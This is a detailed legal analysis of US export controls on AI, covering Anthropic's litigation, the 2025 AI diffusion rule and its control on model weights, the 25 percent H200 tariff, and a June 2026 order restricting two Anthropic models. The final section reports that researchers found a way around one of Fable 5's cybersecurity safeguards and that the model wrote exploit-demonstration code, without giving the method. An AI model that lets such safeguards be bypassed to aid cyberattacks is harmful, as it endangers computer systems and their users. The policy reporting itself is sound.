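If the government had punished Anthropic through ECRA, for example by requiring a license for each of its foreign customers, the company would have kept its constitutional claims but lost most of its other claims.

| What Anthropic could use | Where it came from | Under ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| The government's record | The APA in California, the 2018 act in Washington | No automatic right to it |
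| A test of whether the reasons were rational and genuine | The same two laws | Not available |
| A judge's own reading of the statute | The same two laws | Only a check for plain violations, if the company sues |
| A remedy for skipped steps | The same two laws | Only if the step was a clear command from Congress |
| A claim of retaliation for speech | First Amendment | Probably available |
| A right to notice | Fifth Amendment | Probably available to an American company |

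Most of the errors Lin found would not have met the ultra vires test. Hegseth signed a finding that no less intrusive measure would work, and a court applying that test would probably not ask whether he believed it. The rule about who writes the risk assessment comes from a regulation, and the court in *Esquel* doubted that breaking a regulation is enough. Even the contractor ban would have been harder to attack, since BIS could have cited ECRA's catch-all clause.

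The constitutional claims would also have been harder to prove. Anthropic saw Michael's memorandum only after it sued, and the memorandum became some of its best evidence of retaliation. Courts hearing constitutional claims can look beyond an administrative record and often let the plaintiff demand documents, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. But a company usually needs some sign of a bad motive before a judge will allow that. Anthropic had the President's and Hegseth's posts, whereas a company that receives a private is-informed letter may have no similar evidence.

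Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, companies that challenge export controls in Washington will face the panel's narrow view of retaliation and its acceptance of notice after the fact.

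## The January 2025 AI diffusion rule and its control on model weights

In the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, restricted exports of model weights. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it in November 2026. No court ever ruled on it, whereas two courts ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic within seven months of the company's lawsuits.

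### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The notice of its follow-up rule in the Federal Register (2023) describes one set of controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and another on certain chipmaking machines. Exporters needed a license to send these items to China because BIS had concluded that the items would help China modernize its military, design weapons and monitor its citizens.

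The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density that it still uses. It also extended the license requirement to most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

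Under both earlier rules, BIS restricted even small numbers of chips, but only for countries and buyers it considered risky. With the diffusion rule, it aimed to control large numbers of chips going almost anywhere, because a big enough cluster in any country could train an advanced model.

### A license for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a license to export a top-tier (3A090.a) chip to any country, but relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer was located and headquartered. The tier numbers below are common shorthand, also used in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

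| Tier | Places | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No license for companies based in this tier, if they certify how they will use the chips | No license for companies based in this tier |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial, but tier 1 companies could store weights here under security rules |
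| 3 | Macau and D:5 countries, such as China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap in H200s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if its government promised to protect the chips. Companies also had several ways to get chips outside the cap:

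- *Small orders.* A buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license.
- *Manufacturing.* Companies could receive chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store them, but not to train models.
- *National approval.* A data center operator that passed a security review could install about 40,000 H200s' worth of computing power in a given country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027.
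- *Universal approval.* A tier 1 company could get one approval for data centers in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in tier 1 and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

BIS set the limits for nationally approved operators about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It wanted companies to train those models in the United States and partner countries. Customers elsewhere could still use the models through apps and online interfaces, on which BIS placed no new restrictions.

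### The control on weights

BIS listed model weights under ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the "parameters" of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant every value the model learned in training. Operations used for fine-tuning counted toward that threshold, but those used to collect and prepare the data did not.

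An H200 can perform about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. If 25,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach the threshold in about 117 days.

BIS gave three main reasons for controlling weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but having the weights makes those safeguards easier to remove. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. And a country without thousands of advanced chips cannot train equivalent weights itself, so the controls on chips and weights supported each other.

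The threshold was less convincing as a measure of danger. BIS chose it because, for a given model design, more computing power generally produces a better model. But BIS also wrote that better algorithms were giving closed developers more capability from the same computing power. As that continued, a developer could have built an equally dangerous model below the threshold. BIS promised to consider better measures as they became available.

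BIS also contradicted itself about how it would judge applications. It first wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" for these weights, then said it would presume approval for tier 1 destinations. In the regulation itself, it presumed denial only for companies based outside tier 1.

A tier 1 company that stored model weights in a tier 2 country had to meet detailed security rules. According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights.

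### What the control left out

The rule let anyone export published weights without a license. The National Law Review connects this exclusion to the general principle that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to "published" software and technology. BIS also excluded published weights because it knew of no published model above the threshold and thought open models helped small companies and independent safety researchers. It reserved the right to reconsider the exclusion, although a control on publishing weights would invite free-speech claims.

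A closed model was also exempt if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one available for free. The effective threshold could therefore rise above 10²⁶ operations, and a Chinese laboratory could loosen the American control by publishing a strong model.

Developers could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private. They needed no license if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

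### How the control reached models trained abroad

BIS extended the control to foreign models by treating a data center as a factory and the weights as its product. For example, the control could cover a French company selling a copy of the weights of a large closed model to a company in Brazil, if it had trained the model in Paris on Nvidia chips from Taiwan.

1. The chips were subject to the EAR because Nvidia and its suppliers had used American technology to make them.
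2. The chips counted as a "major component" of the "plant" that produced the weights.
3. The weights were therefore subject to the EAR, even though a French company had trained them in France.
4. The French company needed an American license for the sale, and BIS would presume denial because the buyer was based in tier 2.

Fine-tuning the weights on chips that BIS did not control would not have freed them.

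BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers based outside tier 1 who rented computing power to train models above the threshold. If such a customer later exported the weights without a license, the cloud company might have aided and abetted the violation. After *FedEx*, the company could owe a civil penalty even if it did not know about the export.

### Whether weights are "technology"

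ECRA gives the government power over "items", defined as commodities, software and technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities that include developing, producing, using or maintaining an item, and ECRA uses the word in much the same sense. Weights are information, and a model without them produces meaningless output, so BIS could argue that they are necessary for using the model and therefore count as technology.

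A developer could reply that model weights are neither technology nor software. On this argument, technology has usually meant know-how, such as blueprints and manuals, which a person can learn from, and nobody learns to build or run a model by reading billions of its weights. The weights look more like part of the model than information about it, which would make them software. But the EAR define software as a collection of programs, meaning sequences of instructions, and weights are closer to the data that a program works on.

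A court would probably reject that conclusion. Congress used three broad words, and it would be strange for a law to cover a program and the instructions for using it but not the numbers that make the program work. The developer would also gain little from citing *Van Loon*, because closed weights, unlike the Tornado Cash code, have an owner who controls them.

The choice between "technology" and "software" matters more for deemed exports. If a court classified weights as software that was not source code, a laboratory in California could give a visiting Chinese researcher access to them without a license, but would still need one to send them to Shanghai. BIS had already narrowed this problem by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in tier 1.

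BIS's control over foreign models was harder to justify. ECRA covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but does not define the phrase. In the French example, BIS claimed jurisdiction over the weights because it claimed jurisdiction over the chips, and it claimed the chips because they were produced with American technology. A judge reading the statute independently might think that went too far. BIS could answer that it already had a foreign direct product rule in 2018, when Congress kept the existing regulations in force. An *ultra vires* claim would probably fail because the undefined phrase does not clearly prohibit the control.

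### A process BIS did not use

Section 4817 of ECRA sets out a separate procedure for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) draws three tests for AI controls from it. Officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

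This gave a developer a possible way around the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because ECRA itself requires BIS to take comments in this process. The developer could argue that the weights of the most advanced models are clearly an emerging technology, so BIS had to identify them through this process before controlling them.

BIS justified the weights control by citing ECRA's general statement of policy, not section 4817, and listed the weights for reasons of "regional stability". It could have defended that choice with *Esquel*, where a duty to list some threats did not stop BIS from listing others. Section 4817 likewise requires the government to look for emerging technologies but does not forbid controlling them in other ways. The developer's argument is still better than most, because it starts from a mandatory procedure.

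Cremean thinks that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions and that Congress deliberately wrote ECRA broadly. But she argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that BIS should keep any new ones narrow.

### Whether the caps served ECRA's purposes

The caps applied to friendly countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. A challenger could argue that the caps exceeded the "extent necessary" under ECRA, because 50,000 chips in Warsaw do not threaten the United States, and that BIS was really trying to decide where the world's AI industry would grow.

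BIS answered that limits on China alone were easy to avoid, because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It also noted that ECRA refers to the military potential of "any other country", not just of adversaries. BIS argued that the caps were "tailored", as the act recommends, because countries could still train any model short of the most advanced.

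Critics thought the caps would weaken American technological leadership. Jenner & Block quotes an April 2025 letter from seven Republican senators, who warned that the rule would push countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The senators may have been right, but courts usually leave such predictions to the executive.

Under the APA, a challenger would have had a stronger case against the chip caps. BIS gave every tier 2 country the same default cap, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, had the same default limit as Malta, with about half a million. BIS might have replied that the danger depends on the size of a computing cluster rather than a country's population, but a national cap does not set a limit for each cluster. A court applying the arbitrary and capricious test could have required BIS to explain why it chose national caps.

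BIS would not have had to explain its worldwide cap in an ultra vires case, and ECRA does not forbid the President from limiting quantities. But the cap was new enough that challengers could have raised the major questions doctrine.

### Why no court ruled

BIS invoked ECRA's exemption to issue the rule without first proposing it for public comment. The rule took effect on January 13, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it and invited comments until the same date. BIS said it delayed compliance because ECRA calls for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules, not because the APA required a delay. The docket shows 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

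During those four months companies had reason to lobby the new administration instead of bringing an ultra vires claim that would probably have failed. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. After that, a company would have struggled to show the concrete injury needed to sue. No prosecutions followed in which a defendant could have challenged the rule.

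### Eighteen months on the books

In May 2025, the Commerce Department under the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but it did not change the regulations. Summaries of AI policy often say incorrectly that the administration rescinded the rule that month.

The announcement was unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department "announced" a rescission in the version on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department later confirmed that it would keep the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new rulemaking.

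BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule would have rescinded "portions" of the diffusion rule, but BIS had withdrawn the draft by March 13. Legal procedure did not cause the delay in rescinding the diffusion rule, because ECRA's exemption allowed BIS to publish a short rescission in May 2025 that took effect the same day.

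In the meantime, companies had to decide whether to rely on an announcement that contradicted the written regulations. The law firm Pillsbury says this left them to make "risk-based decisions". A later administration could in theory have tried to penalize shipments from this period, though a company would have had a good argument that the government had told it no license was needed.

The gap also created a problem for the government. BIS had required licenses to export top-tier chips to a list of countries, and the diffusion rule replaced that list with "any destination worldwide". The main written requirement for a license to send an H200 to China was therefore part of a rule BIS had disavowed. A defendant charged with smuggling could have argued that the government was enforcing only the parts it favored. The government could have replied that the text was still law and that prosecutors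 may choose which violations to pursue.

BIS evidently expected exporters to keep following its older restrictions, and Miller & Chevalier (2026) report that it reminded them of this in May 2026. But Morrison Foerster describe a "lack of clarity" about the parts of the rule that codified BIS's earlier guidance.

### Congress and the announcement

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under that 1996 law, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Congress can use a fast procedure to cancel it.

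The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun a process and described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But on May 12, 2026, GAO decided that the refusal to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress, because it suspended the diffusion rule's requirements for everyone. GAO noted that the department expected a "significant positive impact" on the market.

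GAO's decision appeared in the Senate record on May 18, according to congress.wiki (2026). It shows that BIS must still follow some procedural laws despite ECRA's exemption. But Congress could have overturned the announcement only with President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Exporters could not have enforced the decision in court, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing compliance with the Act.

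The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document as its new controls on remote access to chips. The rescission removed 4E091, the worldwide license requirement and several license exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS again did not take comments before making the change.

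### What the exemption allowed the next administration to do

If the APA had applied, BIS would normally have had to take comments before the rescission and be ready to defend its reasons in court. In *State Farm*, for example, insurance companies sued to restore a car safety rule that a new administration had rescinded.

Rescinding the diffusion rule could also have hurt companies that had relied on it, such as a cloud company that had spent money to meet the rule's security standards or a chip buyer in a tier 1 country that had planned around its advantage over competitors in tier 2. ECRA barred them from suing over the rescission under the APA, just as it had barred Nvidia from suing over the original rule.

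Both the exemption and *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) protected the May 2025 announcement. In *Heckler*, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, even under the APA. It left open whether they could review a policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal duties. A challenger might have argued that refusing to enforce an entire rule was such a policy. The formal rescission would have been much easier to challenge, because repealing a regulation is ordinary rulemaking under the APA.

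The exemption therefore makes an AI export control harder to overturn in court but easier for the next administration to drop. Supporters of the weights control could not make BIS defend its decision to remove it.

Export law still covers closed weights in some cases after the removal of 4E091. Cremean explains that items of American origin remain subject to rules about dangerous users and uses even when BIS has not listed the items. A future administration could also restore 4E091 without first asking for comments, in a rule that takes effect the day it is published.

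## The 25 percent charge on H200 chip sales to China

ECRA contains few flat prohibitions that a company could use against BIS in court. One of them bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. Since January 2026, a company that wants to sell Taiwanese-made H200s to China has had to bring them into the United States first, where the chips are subject to a 25 percent tariff. The tariff may violate both ECRA's ban on fees and the Constitution, but the companies that pay it have good reasons not to sue.

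### From a revenue share to a tariff

In April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under BIS's limits. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, in return for licenses. The government published no regulation requiring the payment.

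On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax. The Congressional Research Service notes that he did not specify what the 25 percent applied to. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies.

The administration carried out the plan in two steps. On January 14, 2026, Trump issued Proclamation 11,002, which imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. On January 15, BIS opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), only models already on sale in the United States on that date qualify, which appears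 to exclude chips designed for China, like the H20.

The BIS rule does not mention the 25 percent charge, but it requires exporters to test the chips in the United States and ship them from there, so the chips pass through US customs, where officers collect the charge.

Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* sets out which chips the tariff covers. There are two narrow bands:

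- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, falls in the lower tariff band. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, falls in the upper one. A chip with a TPP of 18,000 could get the same case-by-case review without any tariff, so the bands seem designed to cover these two chips.

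The proclamation also exempts chips imported for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry and government, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add other uses. For an H200 with a declared value of $30,000, the tariff therefore depends on where the chip is going and how it gets there:

| Route | Tariff | BIS's license policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a data center in Virginia | $0 | No license needed |
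| Taiwan to an American laboratory, then Shanghai | $7,500 | Case-by-case review |
| Taiwan directly to Shanghai | $0 | Presumption of denial |
| An American factory, if one made H200s, to Shanghai | $0 | Case-by-case review |

Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback. The proclamation forbids drawback for this tariff, as with other recent Section 232 tariffs. Pillsbury suggests that exporters might still avoid the tariff with a temporary import bond, which lets goods enter duty-free for testing if they leave within a set time. But the government could lose the whole 25 percent if customs officials allowed this, so exporters can't be sure officials would.

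### ECRA's ban on license fees

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Congressional Research Service says this wording arguably bars the government from using a different statute, such as Section 232, to charge for an ECRA license.

Critics have good evidence that the charge is connected to the export permission. Trump announced the two together, and the proclamation and the BIS rule appeared a day apart and cover the same two chips. Morgan Lewis also says that Trump, when announcing the tariff, linked it to his earlier promise to allow H200 exports in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

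The government's best answer is that Congress barred charges "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application, which sounds like a ban on filing fees. An importer owes the tariff when the chips enter the country, even if BIS later refuses the license. A company that made H200s in the United States would need the same license but pay no tariff. The tariff might also apply to a few chips that stay in the country, if their use fits none of the exemptions.

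Oddly, this reading would bar BIS from charging an exporter $50 to review its application but let the government collect $7,500 on every chip it allowed the exporter to ship. A judge looking for the best reading of the statute might well side with the critics. But the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, and in an ultra vires case an honest disagreement about what "in connection with" means would favor the government.

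The August 2025 deal was more vulnerable to this objection because Nvidia and AMD promised a share of their sales directly in return for licenses. Moving the charge to the border let the administration cite a statute for it and tied it less directly to the license.

### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress cannot waive it. If the H200 tariff is really a tax on exports, it is invalid even if Section 232 and ECRA both allow it.

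The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), it struck down a tax on bills of lading, the receipts that go with cargo, for exported goods. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it rejected a tax on insurance for export shipments, even though the tax did not single out exports. But it has let the government tax an exporter's net income. It explained in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) that the government may impose a general property tax if it does not tax goods "in course of exportation" or "because of their intended exportation".

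The H200 tariff looks very much like a tax on intended exports. If two identical chips arrive on the same plane, one bound for Virginia and the other for Shanghai, only the Shanghai chip incurs the $7,500 tariff. Morgan Lewis reports that the administration presented the tariff as aimed at chips intended for export.

The government would reply that it taxes the chips when they arrive, and the Constitution allows taxes on imports. In *A.G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), the Court treated a shipment of baseball goods as exports once the seller handed them to the carrier that would take them abroad. An H200 on its way to a testing laboratory has not reached that stage. Since 1789, Congress has also taxed imported goods that merchants later sold abroad, and has refunded the duty by statute when it chose to. The tariff also does not fall on every chip that leaves the country, since chips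 that enter for repair are exempt even if they then go back to a foreign owner.

But the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it. Otherwise, a Taiwanese factory could send them straight to China. If routing them through an American laboratory turns an export tax into an import tariff, the government could tax exports of any foreign-made product it has the power to license.

A reasonable reply is that the framers adopted the clause largely to protect states that depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, and that a Taiwanese chip that spends a few days in a laboratory is hardly a product of any state. None of the cases above involved goods that the government had forced to pass through the country.

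The government could also defend the charge as a "user fee", a payment for services such as the security review, but this would probably fail. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court unanimously held that exporters did not have to pay a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of their cargo's value, because a cargo's value does not reflect how much the ship uses the harbor. The H200 tariff also depends on value, at a rate 200 times as high, and testing a cheap chip costs about the same as testing an expensive one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have made the user-fee argument.

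The critics' strongest objection is probably based on the Export Clause. They would not have to show that an official plainly exceeded a statute, and judges have never deferred much to presidents on what counts as an export tax.

### Whether the tariff "adjusts" imports

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the quantity or circumstances of its import threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees, and *Learning Resources* contrasted Section 232 with IEEPA on that point. Critics therefore have to argue that this particular tariff does not adjust imports.

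The Secretary had found that the United States makes too few chips for its own needs and depends on foreign suppliers. A tariff on H200s that pass through a U.S. laboratory on their way to China does little to address either problem. By ordering the chips into the country for testing, the government arguably increased imports in order to tax them. In August 2025, four months before the Secretary reported his findings, the administration had already announced its plan to take a share of China sales. As of March 2026, it had not published his report.

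Trade figures support the critics. Because of the data-center exemption, importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

In the government's favor, a company can avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States, as the Secretary's findings call for. The administration can also describe the tariff as the first stage of a larger program. The proclamation warns of broader tariffs, and in September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broader tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). But the program has moved slowly. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*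 (Stan, 2026) found in late August that the government had still not published a review of the data-center market due on July 1.

A company seems unlikely to build an American production line for an aging chip just to save 25 percent on sales to one country. But judges seldom ask whether a tariff is well designed. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court let Trump double the Section 232 tariff on Turkish steel, although he acted after the statute's deadlines had passed. *Loper Bright* may have weakened judicial deference in such cases. Even so, "adjust" is a loose word, and a court could decide that raising the price of an import adjusts it, whatever the President hoped to gain.

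### Who could bring the case

ECRA's exemption from the APA does not apply to the tariff, which was imposed under a different law. A company that pays the tariff can sue for a refund in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York that hears customs disputes. U.S. Shoe began its case there. If Nvidia imports the chips itself, the money it paid would easily give it standing.

Nvidia could lose far more by winning a suit against the tariff than it pays under it, since the government could respond by denying the licenses. Nvidia does better paying $7,500 to sell a $30,000 chip than recovering the $7,500 and losing the sale. BIS could also restore the presumption of denial in a rule that took effect the same day, and ECRA would keep Nvidia from challenging that rule under the APA.

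People with less to lose would have trouble with standing:

- *Chinese buyers* may pay higher prices because of the tariff, but they usually do not pay it themselves, and they could not easily prove that Nvidia would lower its prices if a court struck it down.
- *American companies that compete with the buyers* might say that H200s help their Chinese rivals. That harm comes from the export licenses, and ending the tariff would only make the chips cheaper.
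- *Citizens and members of Congress* who oppose the sales generally cannot sue just because they think the government is breaking the law.

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court in January 2026, arguing that ECRA prohibits payments in connection with an export license. They asked only for access to company records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by managers. Even a complete victory would not have produced a judgment on the tariff. The Congressional Research Service described the petition two months later and reported no ruling on it.

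The records might have helped them bring a later suit against Nvidia's directors, but that suit would have been difficult. ECRA forbids charging a fee but not paying one, and directors who paid it to reopen a large market could say they were serving the shareholders.

An Intel investor sued in March 2026 over a different deal, the government's purchase of a 10 percent stake in the company. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reports that the suit seeks money and names Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants.

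The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress may decide in practice whether arrangements like this one continue. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), would require BIS to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced chip sales to China and would let Congress block them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would not settle the constitutional question, because Congress cannot authorize an export tax.

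### How many chips reached China

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, cited his authority under ECRA to publish details of some normally confidential license applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

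The United States granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

U.S. records of the chip approvals carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under China's own import licenses. James (2026)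 adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the two companies had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be $600 million, though the actual duty depends on the value declared at import, not the sale price. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

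AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales. Even if those chips made up the whole amount, each would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Either Nvidia booked most of the revenue from these chips in another period or the estimate is too high.

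The halt could leave Nvidia with fewer sales at risk if it sues for a refund. An importer generally has two years to bring this kind of tariff case, so Nvidia could wait to see whether the Chinese market reopens, and sue if it does not. But Nvidia would still need BIS's approval to sell newer chips in many other countries.

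## The June 2026 order cutting foreign access to two Anthropic models

Anthropic, like Nvidia, had commercial reasons to avoid suing the Commerce Department. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed an export license to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide and negotiated, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead.

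The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its earlier AI controls covered chips and model weights, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives neither. The user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer. Whether the order was lawful depends mainly on whether that exchange is an export.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

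Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS sends privately to a single company. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, which covered exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Legion's complaint, as described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

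The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

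On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

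Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it collects this information, it could comply with a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals.

### How serious the weakness was

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

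Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, described the bypass as narrow and said the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including a small model of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model.

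More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

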